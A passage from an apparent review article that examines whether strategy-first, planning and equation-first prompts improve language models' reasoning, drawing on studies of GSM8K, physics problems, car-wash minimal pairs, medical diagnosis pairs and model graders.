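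On GSM8K, one worked example with a matching strategy helped Llama3-8B about as much as the request for a strategy. The model scored 74.91% with the plain prompt and the example, 73.16% with the strategy-first prompt alone, and 76.57% with the strategy-first prompt and the example. The researchers report that ordinary examples made little difference, which suggests that the matching matters, but they don't give those scores. On ARC-Challenge, the matched example lowered Llama's accuracy from 80.60% to 73.40%.

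### Which part of the prompt helps?

The strategy-first prompt also tells the model that it is an expert and uses markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues tested parts of the prompt on Mistral-7B. Adding just the expert role, with markdown formatting, raised accuracy from 29.13% to 32.28% on AQuA and from 67.20% to 71.20% on ARC-Challenge. The full prompt reached 33.60% and 72.20%. The role and formatting thus produced about 70% of the gain on AQuA and 80% on ARC-Challenge without any request for a strategy.

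The full prompt's remaining advantage on AQuA is about three of the test's 254 questions, though asking for a strategy may still be useful. Adding the workflow without markdown raised the AQuA score to 33.07%, so several different additions seem to improve the score by about the same amount. Small models may benefit from almost any longer and more careful prompt.

A simpler prompt, without the expert role or the rules, gives a somewhat cleaner test. It just asks for the most effective strategy before the solution. The researchers explained their idea to another model, Qwen2-72B, which wrote the prompt. The prompt raised the AQuA score from 29.13% to 31.89%, or about seven more right answers.

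The prompt helped all three sizes of Llama 2 tested, but larger models gained somewhat less. Wang and colleagues read the replies and found that larger models more often stated a strategy even under the plain prompt. An instruction to state a strategy adds less if a model already does so without it.

The researchers also compared seven models on high-school maths, StrategyQA and object tracking. The median gain over these 21 comparisons was about 2.5 points. One entry is inconsistent, because the score of Llama3.1-70B on StrategyQA rises from 64.67% to 82.33% but the printed gain is 1.33 points. The baseline is probably wrong, since the printed gain implies a baseline of 81.00%, and 64.67% is also another model's score in the same part of the table.

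### Principles, plans and equations

Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Take a Step Back*, have the model answer a more general question before it solves the original one. For a science problem, this means naming the principles involved. To find how a gas's pressure changes when its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold, the model first recalls the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. The pressure is proportional to temperature divided by volume, so it falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its old value. If the original question is which school someone attended in the autumn of 1954, the more general question covers the person's whole education.

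Plan-and-Solve replaces the usual instruction to think step by step with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. A longer version also tells the model to extract the relevant numbers and calculate intermediate results. The plan divides the task into parts, and the model does not have to name a principle.

In *Forest for the Trees*, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) add a step before the strategy. In their Overarching Prompting, the model restates the whole problem in general terms, without the details, and then describes a way to solve that kind of problem. The restatement should in theory weaken surface cues, because it removes many of the original words.

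*Formula-One Prompting* (Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that asks the model for the equations that govern the problem. The model lists what it is given and what it has to find, writes the key equations, and then solves them in steps, with code or directly.

All four methods rely on what the model can recall. Physics Reasoner, a system by Pang and colleagues, instead gives the model a collection of 122 formulas, each with a description and definitions of its variables. The model extracts the known quantities, retrieves formulas, writes a program and checks its work against two lists of common mistakes.

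The table gives one main result for each method.

| Method | Models and test | Compared with | Comparison score | Score with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Back | PaLM 2, high-school physics | Plain chain of thought | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| Plan-and-Solve, longer version | GPT-3, six arithmetic tests | Plain chain of thought | 70.4% | 76.7% |
| Physics Reasoner | GPT-4 Turbo, three sets of college physics problems | Writing a program | 47.1% | 53.0% |
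| Overarching Prompting | Llama 3 70B, college physics | Chain of thought with examples | 66.9% | 70.6% |
| Formula-One Prompting | Five reasoning models, four tests | Plain chain of thought | 55.3% | 61.1% |

These gains aren't comparable because the models, tests and baselines all differ, but they show that different requests can each raise average scores by several points.

### What changes when the model names a principle first

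Step-Back is the most direct test of whether naming a principle first helps models answer physics questions. Zheng and colleagues report that it corrected answers to 20.5% of the questions and introduced errors in 11.9%. These figures match 31 and 18 of the test's 151 questions, so it introduced about three errors for every five it fixed, which an average gain can hide.

The gain over plain chain of thought was smaller for GPT-4, from 82.9% to 84.5%. Liao and colleagues later tested Step-Back on college physics and found almost no benefit with two other models. ChatGPT scored 54.9% with Step-Back and 54.7% with plain chain of thought, while Llama 3 70B scored 66.5% and 66.9%. A third model gained 2.7 points. Liao and colleagues used a harder test and gave every method two worked examples, so their results don't contradict the original ones, but they suggest that the benefit depends heavily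 on the set-up.

Results on multi-hop questions were mixed. With Step-Back, PaLM 2's accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 38.7% to 42.6%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. On StrategyQA, it scored 82.7% with Step-Back, slightly below the 83.6% it scored with plain chain of thought. It reached 86.4% only when it also used the general question to retrieve documents, and retrieval without Step-Back gave 84.2%.

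Zheng and colleagues sorted the physics errors that remained under Step-Back and found that over 90% came after the model had stated the principles. Most were faulty reasoning or arithmetic. Naming the principles was rarely the problem, so a prompt aimed at that step can do little about most of the remaining errors.

The formula collection in Physics Reasoner gives a similar result. On one set of 73 problems, GPT-3.5 scored 28.8% when it wrote a program without help. Access to the formulas raised this to 30.1%, or one more problem, and adding the two checklists raised it to 38.4%. A handbook of formulas helped far more in Ran and colleagues' tests, but they had selected mechanisms that the model usually got wrong. Pang and colleagues didn't test the checklists without the formulas, so the checklists might have been less useful on their own. They also took the formulas from the kind of textbooks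 that supplied the test problems, which should have favoured their system.

The checklists worked better than a general request to improve an answer. With GPT-4 Turbo, the general request corrected 8.7% of the wrong answers but made 26.0% of the right ones wrong, while Physics Reasoner corrected 16.7% and made 3.9% wrong. One of its checklists contains specific questions, such as whether the calculation uses appropriate formulas and whether the model has confused two constants.

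### Errors of understanding

Plan-and-Solve examines most closely which errors remain when a model plans first. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same 100 GSM8K problems with the plain prompt and with both versions of their own prompt, then categorized the wrong answers.

| Type of error | Plain chain of thought | Plan-and-Solve | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 27 | 26 | 27 |
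| Left out a step | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Calculated wrongly | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Planning reduced missing steps, but errors of understanding stayed the same. Subtracting because of a misread "less" would presumably count as an error of understanding, and a model that makes this error can still write a coherent plan for subtracting. However, errors of understanding are a broad category, and 100 problems are too few to rule out a small improvement.

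An abstract restatement might do more for understanding. Liao and colleagues illustrate this with a heat pump that takes heat from outdoors at 7°C and delivers 15,000 joules indoors at 27°C. What is the least work it needs? On the absolute temperature scale these are about 280 and 300 kelvin, so the answer is

15,000 × (1 − 280/300) = 1,000 joules

With plain chain-of-thought prompting, the model treated the pump as a refrigerator because it extracts heat from outdoors, so it used the refrigerator formula and eventually chose 2,000 joules. With Overarching Prompting, the model used the formula above and answered correctly.

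Liao and colleagues attribute the error to associations with local details, and the phrase "extract heat" may have suggested a refrigerator. But that formula also gives 1,000 joules when applied correctly. The model used Celsius temperatures, set up one of its ratios incorrectly and dropped a minus sign. As with the capacitor, a better answer under a new prompt doesn't show that the choice of formula caused the first error.

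Abstraction can also make an answer worse. In a sample of ChatGPT's remaining errors on StrategyQA, 27% occurred because the analysis had made the question too broad. On GSM8K, the model sometimes followed its outline too rigidly or explained how to solve the problem without solving it.

### Equation-first prompts and recent models

Formula-One Prompting is the most informative of these methods about recent models, because Nitarach and colleagues tested it on systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average gain was 5.76 points, but this figure weights four tests equally, even though they range from 18 to 1,438 problems. Nearly 90% of the gain comes from finance and cryptography, which together supply about a tenth of the problems. Weighting the tests by size reduces the gain to roughly 2.7 points.

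The finance test contributed most, with a rise from 43.0% to 56.3%. Some of this rise may come from putting answers in the right format, which is useful, rather than from choosing better formulas. In the researchers' example, the other prompts led to a result of about 6.25%, but the question required a decimal, 0.063. Writing down what the question asks for helped the model notice this.

Adding only the request for equations to an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt corrected 168 of GPT-5's answers and made 144 correct ones wrong, out of 1,916 problems. Across all five models, this addition raised accuracy on the competition problems by 1.58 points, a small gain but unlikely to be chance. The full method raised GPT-5's accuracy by 2.55 points on physics problems with a definite answer, but by only 0.44 on comparable maths problems. This fits the idea that equations help most where standard laws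 apply, although the two sets of problems also differ in difficulty.

The researchers then had three other models examine 88 of the failures. By majority vote, 73.3% had the right equations and went wrong later, while 25.6% had a wrong equation that led to a wrong answer. The model recovered from a wrong equation in only 1.2%. Nitarach and colleagues take this as a sign that models rarely correct themselves, but the sample contained only failures, so it excluded any case where a model fixed its equation and then answered correctly.

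A separate test, in which GPT-5 had to verify its equations before continuing, gives better evidence for their view. The requirement produced one more right answer on 200 finance problems, and the model never openly revised an equation. Writing a formula down first makes it easy to inspect, but the model may still build on it as it would on any other early step.

Asking for equations can even lead a model to use the wrong method. When the task was to sort a list of words, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 46.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98.4% to 56.0%, and the models often tried to express the sorting as equations. Nitarach and colleagues included this task as a deliberate misuse of their prompt, which they recommend only for applied mathematics. But a general assistant would first have to recognise what kind of task it has been given, which is itself a form of method selection.

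### Training models to prefer useful strategies

A prompt can ask for a strategy but can't make the model good at judging one. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Strategies*, try to train this ability. They define the utility of a strategy s for a problem x as the probability that a given model solves the problem when it follows that strategy:

q(x, s) = P(correct | x, s)

A strategy's utility depends on the model that uses it, so an elegant proof may have low utility for a small model that can't complete it.

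To estimate utility, the researchers had a small model write eight strategies for each of 32,000 problems and attempt the problem 24 times with each strategy. They compared strategies in pairs and kept a pair only if one strategy was at least 90% likely to be better. For example, 18 successes against 10 would qualify (the probability is about 99%), but 14 against 12 would not, because the difference could easily be chance. A large model removed doubtful pairs and wrote additional examples of good and bad strategies.

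Zhang and colleagues used the resulting 65,610 pairs to train a second model that scores a strategy without access to the solution. They then trained the solver by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a high-scoring strategy. The strategy score counts only if the answer is correct.

Adding the strategy score to training raised average accuracy by 1.87 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.64 for Qwen3-8B and 2.93 for a small Llama model. The four tests were all competition maths, and three have only 30 or 40 problems each. On the fourth, which has 500 problems, the gains were 0.70, 0.62 and 1.72 points respectively.

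The two Qwen models gained more from a simpler change. Before any reinforcement learning, training them on solutions that begin with a strategy gave scores 4.5 and 5.2 points higher than training on ordinary chains of thought of similar total length. The Llama model gained only 0.2 points from this. A much larger model wrote the strategies, but that doesn't seem to explain the final result, because Qwen3-4B's final score fell by only 0.6 points when it wrote the strategies itself.

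The learned score somewhat predicts which strategies lead to correct answers. When the researchers ranked 20 strategies by score for each of 600 problems, answers based on the top fifth were right 80.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the bottom fifth. The narrow gap suggests that most strategies the trained model wrote were about equally workable, or that the score separates them only weakly.

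None of these tests includes a misleading cue, and the training might not protect against one. If a word such as "altogether" correctly signals addition in most training problems, strategies that rely on it will usually succeed, and the scoring model will learn to give them high scores. Adding minimal pairs to the training problems would change this, because the same strategy would then succeed on one version and fail on the other.

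## Does planning first stop the cue from deciding the answer?

Strategy-first prompting raised scores on ordinary test questions, most of which contain no misleading cue. A prompt can raise those scores by preventing skipped steps or correcting the answer's format, without reducing the cue's influence. A direct test needs tasks where the cue suggests a wrong answer, and ideally a matching version of each task where it suggests the right one.

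### Writing down the task first

The largest effect so far comes from the car wash question. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. InterviewMate had answered "drive" when other systems answered "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of its instructions was responsible. For *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

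One set used STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a scheme that job candidates use to structure interview answers. The model has to describe the situation, the goal, an action that would achieve it and the expected outcome. This differs slightly from Wang and colleagues' strategy-first prompt because the model states its goal before it considers a method.

| Instructions | Recommended driving |
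|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus STAR, the facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts described a user called Sarah, who was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. Even with the car's location in the prompt, the model usually recommended walking. STAR added no facts but worked much better, and a difference as large as 17 against 6 is unlikely to be due to chance. The further gains, to 19 and then 20, total only three answers and could be due to chance.

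Longer replies don't explain the improvement either. The adviser role alone raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, close to the 7.9 seconds with STAR, but produced no correct answers. Jo didn't try any other structured format, so we can't tell whether four different headings would have worked as well.

The replies suggest that the wording of the Task line determined whether the model answered correctly. The line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct replies, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and mainly about the person in the three wrong ones. A line about getting the car there already contains the hidden constraint, so the rest of the reply only has to follow from it. However, a model that was already likely to answer "drive" might also word the task this way. One could test this by writing the Task line for the model, once about the car and once about the person,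 and letting it complete the reply.

Whenever the model failed to recommend driving, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected itself in 53 of 54 cases without STAR, but in only 2 of 4 with it. Jo concludes that a wrong answer is harder to undo once the model has built a structured argument for it. This fits the evidence that models build on their own early mistakes, but the STAR result comes from only four replies.

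### The same instructions in a longer prompt

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. With the short STAR prompt, the model recommended driving in all 20 attempts, and in all 100 attempts of a larger run. With InterviewMate's full prompt, which is over 60 lines long and includes the STAR steps, the same model recommended driving in none of 20 attempts with one job candidate's profile and in six of 20 with another's.

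Jo didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so the perfect score doesn't establish that STAR helped. The newer model might have answered correctly anyway. The comparison between the short and long prompts is more informative because both contain STAR. The long one even adds a question about "the goal or constraint" to the Task step, which should have helped.

Jo's explanation is that the long prompt reverses the order of the reply. The prompt includes the instruction "lead with specifics", which Jo takes to mean giving the conclusion first. That would leave the STAR steps too late to affect it. In a separate manual test, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. A user reading the reply as it appears would see the wrong advice first.

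But that reply wasn't typical of the main experiment. According to Jo's automatic check, none of the 20 replies with the first profile mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the second profile, seven did, but only two of those also recommended driving. So in 29 of the 34 failures, the reply never mentioned this requirement. A correct plan that came too late can't explain these failures, although an early "walk" may have shaped the steps that followed.

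Unlike the short prompt, the long one also has the model play a candidate in a job interview, with a suggested length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four steps. It has no explicit instruction to put the conclusion first. To isolate the effect of order, one could add an instruction to the short STAR prompt to give the recommendation either at the start or at the end of the answer.

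Jo also corrects part of the first study. InterviewMate's original "drive" could not be reproduced, and it probably didn't come from STAR.

Both studies use one question and one family of models, and the correct answer is always "drive". Instructions that made Claude favour driving would have scored just as well. Jo didn't test a question where walking is the right answer, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. The feasibility checks that Wu and colleagues tried have the same weakness.

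### Planning prompts on minimal pairs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested planning prompts on both kinds of question, using the minimal pairs in CORE-100. One prompt was to think step by step, another was to list the conditions that must be true for the goal to be accomplished, and a third was to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. The last two should make a model more likely to write the kind of Task line that worked for Jo.

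The researchers measured how much each prompt changed selectivity:

ΔS = Δp_A − Δp_R

As before, p_A and p_R are how often the model picks the constrained action with and without the constraint. If a prompt makes a model answer "drive" ten percentage points more often in both versions, the changes cancel and ΔS is zero.

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
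| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Six of the twelve changes are negative. Only one of the twelve changes, DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041, remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for twelve comparisons. That gain is equivalent to about two more right answers per hundred questions.

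A fourth prompt seriously harmed performance. It told models to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable and to check whether their answer would still achieve the goal. DeepSeek R1 then chose the constrained action 31 points more often when no constraint applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy hardly changed on questions where the constraint did apply, so testing only those questions would not have revealed the harm.

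Planning helped much less here than in Jo's first study. Claude Opus 4.6 had little room to improve, since it already respected every constraint that applied. GPT-5.4 had more room, because it got only 47% of the car-wash-type questions right, but each of the three planning prompts raised its accuracy on the constrained versions by just 0.4 points. Even if that whole gain came from the 16 car-wash-type questions, accuracy on them would have risen only to about 50%.

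Stating the requirement in the question worked better, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy on the constrained versions from 92% to 97%. Asking the model to list the requirements itself rarely changed its choice. Such a list can easily miss the important requirement. For a trip to have new tyres fitted, a model might write that the shop must be open and have the right tyres in stock, but not that the car must be there.

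The format of the test may also have made the prompts less effective. Each reply had to give the choice on its first line, so a model that doesn't reason before replying would have to choose before writing its plan. Jo blames this order for the failures in the long prompt. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it replies, was the only model that clearly improved. But GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before replying, and no prompt clearly helped it, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

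In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues tried the same four kinds of prompt on ten models and reported much greater harm. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points when the constraint applied and fell by about 40 points when it was absent. The prompts made models mention the constraint, whether or not it applied, in 84% to 96% of their answers, up from 30% to 50%.

A language model graded these answers, so the size of the harm is doubtful. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested such grading by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correct scores they already knew. When given a description of the constraint, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free questions as wrong. Without that description, it made no mistakes. A grader given such a description could also misgrade an answer that mentions the constraint and then rightly sets it aside. On CORE-100,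 where a simple program reads the model's choice, the three main planning prompts changed p_R by at most 5 points.

Li and colleagues gave four models between 256 and 16,384 tokens for thinking. Their results are more useful for the questions where the constraint applied, because grading was reliable there. Accuracy on those questions stayed within 5 points of what the models achieved without thinking, so letting them plan for longer made little difference.

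### How Llama 4 Scout improved its score

A planning prompt can raise a model's overall score while making the model worse at the task the prompt is meant to help with. Wu and colleagues point out that the net gain from a prompt is the share of tasks it fixes minus the share it breaks. Li, Zhang and colleagues found an example when they tested the condition-listing prompt on HOB, their older benchmark. The share of questions that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%.

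The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions.

| Type of question | Questions | Solved without the prompt | Solved with the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint applies | 142 | 95 | 81 | −14 |
| Constraint removed | 141 | 40 | 82 | +42 |
| Other versions and controls | 217 | 121 | 126 | +5 |
| All | 500 | 256 | 289 | +33 |

The prompt was meant to help with the first row, where the model has to notice a constraint, but Llama solved 14 fewer of those questions with it. Without the prompt, Llama often chose the cautious option even when no constraint applied. The prompt seems to have made it less cautious in general, so it avoided many unnecessary precautions but also missed constraints that mattered. The total went up because the first effect was larger.

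GPT-5.4's gain on HOB is harder to dismiss. With the same prompt, its correct answers rose from 102 to 117 on questions where the constraint applied and from 83 to 100 on questions where it was removed. A general shift towards or away from caution would normally improve one of these numbers and worsen the other. HOB also lets models answer freely, so GPT-5.4 could write its list before it chose. This may explain why the prompt helped there and not on CORE-100.

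Other explanations are possible. HOB's paired questions differ in more than the constraint, and counting only perfect sets of ten rewards a model for answering more consistently. The grading is also less reliable for questions without a constraint, where two human graders agreed with HOB's grader in 87% and 75% of cases.

### Knowing that a formula fails

A model that identifies the constraint in the car wash question can take it into account, but in physics a model can identify that a formula doesn't apply and still have no replacement for it. Ran and colleagues tested several kinds of help on problems where the standard formula isn't valid.

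| Help given | Model | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the standard formula fails | 16 open configurations | +0.7 to +8.4 points |
| A reminder of the model's own verdict on the formula | Three models | Less than 1 point either way |
| An instruction to recall relevant formulas first | Qwen3-8B | +1.4 points |
| An instruction to recall relevant formulas first | Qwen3.5-9B | +11.3 points |
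| A handbook of 60 formulas | DeepSeek V4 Flash | From 23% to 54% |
| Only the right formula | DeepSeek V4 Flash | From 23% to 97% |

The warning recovered little of the 13 to 57 points that these configurations had lost.

To test the reminder, the researchers first asked each model whether the standard treatment held in 425 problems where it didn't. Qwen3-8B correctly rejected it in 1.6% of the problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 13.4% and Qwen3.5-9B in 18.1%. The models then tried to solve the problems with or without a reminder that they had rejected the standard treatment. Because they rejected it so rarely, the reminder could have only a small overall effect. But even on the problems where DeepSeek had rejected it, the reminder added only 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

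In another test, DeepSeek had to give a judgement, alongside its solution, on whether the standard formula was valid. It rejected the formula in 32% of the problems where the formula failed and in 6% of those where it held, so its judgements were informative. But they had almost no effect on the kind of error it made. When DeepSeek gave a wrong answer to a problem where the formula failed, the answer matched the formula's value in 52% of the cases where it had called the formula valid and in 53% of those where it had called the formula invalid. In that 53%, the model apparently used the formula despite rejecting it.

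These two percentages leave out correct answers, so they don't include cases where a rejection may have led DeepSeek to the right formula. Correct answers are counted in the reminder test, where the model's verdict had little benefit.

The instruction to recall relevant formulas is the closest of these to strategy-first prompting. It clearly helped Qwen3.5-9B, with a 95% interval from 4.9 to 18.4 points, but its effect on Qwen3-8B was unclear, with an interval from −5.2 to 8.1. One possible reason is that Qwen3.5-9B knows more of the formulas. Before training, there were five mechanisms it never solved, compared with 14 for Qwen3-8B. But the two intervals overlap, so the instruction may not have helped one model more than the other.

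On the 17 mechanisms in the handbook test, giving DeepSeek the handbook added 31 points and giving it only the right formula added another 43, so it had trouble choosing a formula as well as recalling one. A prompt that makes the model compare the formulas before choosing might help, but Ran and colleagues didn't combine the handbook with such a prompt. The 43-point gap slightly overstates the difficulty of choosing, because the model can infer from being given a single formula that the usual one isn't wanted.

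DeepSeek's thinking mode was off in these tests. Leading models with thinking on solved nearly all the altered textbook problems, so they may need such help much less.

### When a plan can help

The results on planning seem to conflict, but they depend on whether the model can write a sound plan and whether it can carry that plan out. Suppose a model writes a sound plan with probability g. It answers correctly with probability a if the plan is sound and with probability b if it isn't. Its accuracy is then

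P(correct) = g × a + (1 − g) × b

In Jo's first STAR test, the Task line was about the car in 17 of 20 replies. Those 17 replies were correct and the other three were wrong, so g was 0.85, a was 1 and b was 0. A planning prompt is most useful when, as here, the model can carry out the right plan and only needs to write it.

The same can happen with questions that link several facts. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a model that invented a date when it answered directly, instead of combining facts it already had. When the researchers gave it a correct breakdown of the question, it found the connecting fact and then the right answer.

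However, a model that writes its own plan works from the prompt containing the cue, so the cue can shape the plan, and g stays low. In one of Jo's examples, the Task line "Get yourself and your car to the car wash efficiently" mentions the car, but "yourself" and "efficiently" make walking seem reasonable again. A misread "less" can likewise shape a plan for an arithmetic problem. GPT-5.4's weak results on the car-wash-type questions may have the same cause, although the requirement to answer on the first line could also explain them.

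In other cases a sound plan isn't enough, because *a* is low too. A model might correctly plan to use a formula that holds for large increases in methane, but it will still fail if it can't produce that formula. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* reports that even with a correct breakdown, a model failed when it didn't know an intermediate fact. In one case, it had answered the full question correctly when asked directly, which suggests it had used a shortcut. A model with such a gap needs the missing fact or formula, and the handbook results suggest it may also need help picking the right one from a long list.

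To find out which problem a model has, researchers could give it a sound plan that someone else has written. If its accuracy rises sharply, its own plans were probably at fault. If accuracy stays low, the model probably lacks a fact or formula, or can't carry out the plan. The test should include both versions of each minimal pair. For example, the task in the plan would be to get the car to the car wash if you want to wash it, but to get yourself there if you are meeting someone. A model that still recommends driving 50 metres to the meeting would not be using the plan to decide.

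## Where does this weakness make models unreliable?

Planning prompts and longer thinking don't reliably remove these errors, so users will sometimes get wrong answers, which can be hard to spot. A model that applies the straight-line formula to a doubling of carbon dioxide gives 5.35 W/m² instead of 3.71. That number is plausible and has the right units, and a program that calculates it runs without an error message. The question looks routine, so the user has little reason to check the answer, even though Ran and colleagues' calculations show that the usual method can be off by half or more. Reading the model's steps may not help either, because the model can leave out the cue that influenced it.

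The risk is greatest when people act on an answer that they can't easily work out themselves, as patients often do.

### Medical cases with one decisive detail

In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), four leading models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Several groups have studied how models handle cases that look familiar but include one detail that rules out the usual answer.

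*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions of this kind. One question describes a patient who was born without a brain and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes bleeding more likely. The drug suggests a brain bleed, which is impossible in this patient, but GPT-4o's response still included it as a possibility. Another question involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, and the response from OpenAI's o1 described special cuffs for measuring it on the forehead, which do not exist.

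Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions, while the best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. To try to rule out missing knowledge as an explanation, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most of a three-physician panel considered reasonable for a new medical graduate. But the questions have no ordinary versions for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from the familiar pattern. The researchers also designed the questions to mislead, and the models are now old.

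A 2025 study by Soffer and colleagues altered well-known ethical cases. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work, gives two examples. In an old puzzle, a boy and his father are in an accident, and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "he's my son". The surgeon is his mother. The researchers changed the puzzle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. In the other case, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. When the researchers changed the story so that the parents had agreed, many models still recommended overriding a refusal. Mount Sinai doesn't report how often models made these errors, which resemble those on the famous puzzles that Malek and colleagues made trivial.

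Researchers can measure such errors with paired cases. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs from patient descriptions in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. To create the second case in each pair, a language model replaced the details that pointed to the first diagnosis with details that pointed to the other, and left the rest unchanged. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

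The table shows how models did on the altered cases whose originals they had diagnosed correctly. The last three columns are percentages of these cases, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Originals diagnosed correctly | Altered case: correct | Altered case: gave the original diagnosis | Altered case: another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
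| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.2% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2 (a medical model) | 45.0% | 16% | 66% | 18% |

In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive symptom. In the rest, it mentioned the symptom but considered it too little or explained it away.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more susceptible, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most original cases and then often repeated those diagnoses on the altered versions. For GPT-5, this conclusion depends on counting only the wrong answers that repeat the original diagnosis. GPT-5 was right on the altered cases as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose errors were spread over more diagnoses.

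The models could often recognise the diagnosis they failed to give. The test included a pair of cases only if at least two of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 agreed that the altered case fitted the new diagnosis. This resembles the car-wash results, where models used the requirement once someone had stated it.

These rates don't apply to typical patients. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diseases were hard to tell apart, which is why GPT-5 diagnosed only 54% of the originals correctly even though it scored 96.3% on the Japanese exam. For the same reason, the original diagnosis was a natural wrong guess for the altered case.

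### Newer models and ordinary mistakes

More recent models did better on a smaller test written by medical experts. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) describes 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, told as a patient or parent might tell them. GPT-5.4 solved 77.4% of the original cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 82.0%. When given altered versions of the cases it had solved, GPT-5.4 failed 25.6% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 25.8%.

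Adewuyi and colleagues present these failures as fixation on the original diagnosis, but they count any wrong diagnosis as a failure. GPT-5.4 also failed 22.6% of the original cases, so it would likely fail about the same share of the altered cases even if they were unrelated to the originals and equally difficult. The gap was wider for Claude, which failed 18.0% of the originals and 25.8% of the altered cases.

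GPT-4o, which had reference documents to consult, failed the altered case in 61 (39%) of the 155 pairs whose original it solved. It also failed the original in 36 (28%) of the 130 pairs whose altered case it solved. The altered cases were harder for it, but many of the failures were probably ordinary inconsistency and had nothing to do with the familiar version.

Text that adds no information can change a diagnosis too. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers inserted repeated, reworded or irrelevant text into cases. The outcome changed in 8.3% to 31.7% of cases, depending on the model and the insertion, and in about 31% for Claude Opus 4.8. A changed outcome isn't always worse, and some outcomes might have changed even if the researchers had rerun the same case without the added text.

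Single phrases may also mislead models that read medical research. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sometimes treated positive numerical results as negative because of words such as "no significant". This is the closest medical parallel to "less" in the butter problem, but the evidence comes from reading selected answers, so we don't know how common the error is.

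### When a model marks the answers

Developers and teachers increasingly use models to grade answers, and a grader can make the same kind of mistake as the model it grades. For example, a grader that Li and colleagues tested on CORE-100 marked almost every correct answer to the constraint-free questions as wrong. Its rubric included the requirement from the constrained version, such as needing a vehicle for a drive-through, and the grader applied it where it didn't hold.

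The grader made no mistakes on the 360 answers to the other versions, so anyone who checked only those would have trusted it. On the constraint-free version, it marked 119 of 120 answers wrong, though only 24 were. Under this grader, a model that answered every pair correctly would score about 50%, the same as a program that always recommends driving. Leaving the requirement out of the rubric fixed the problem.

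A wrong answer key has a similar effect. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. The models were given no solution, the official solution, or a solution that the researchers had corrupted, for example by doubling the main number, flipping a sign or introducing a factor of ten.

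The researchers averaged the five models' marks and compared them with human marks. The average difference was 12.7% of the available marks when the models were given no solution, 8.3% when they were given the official one and 31.6% when they were given the false one. On 652 answers that deserved full marks, the false solution led the models to take off between 29% and 60% of the marks, depending on the model.

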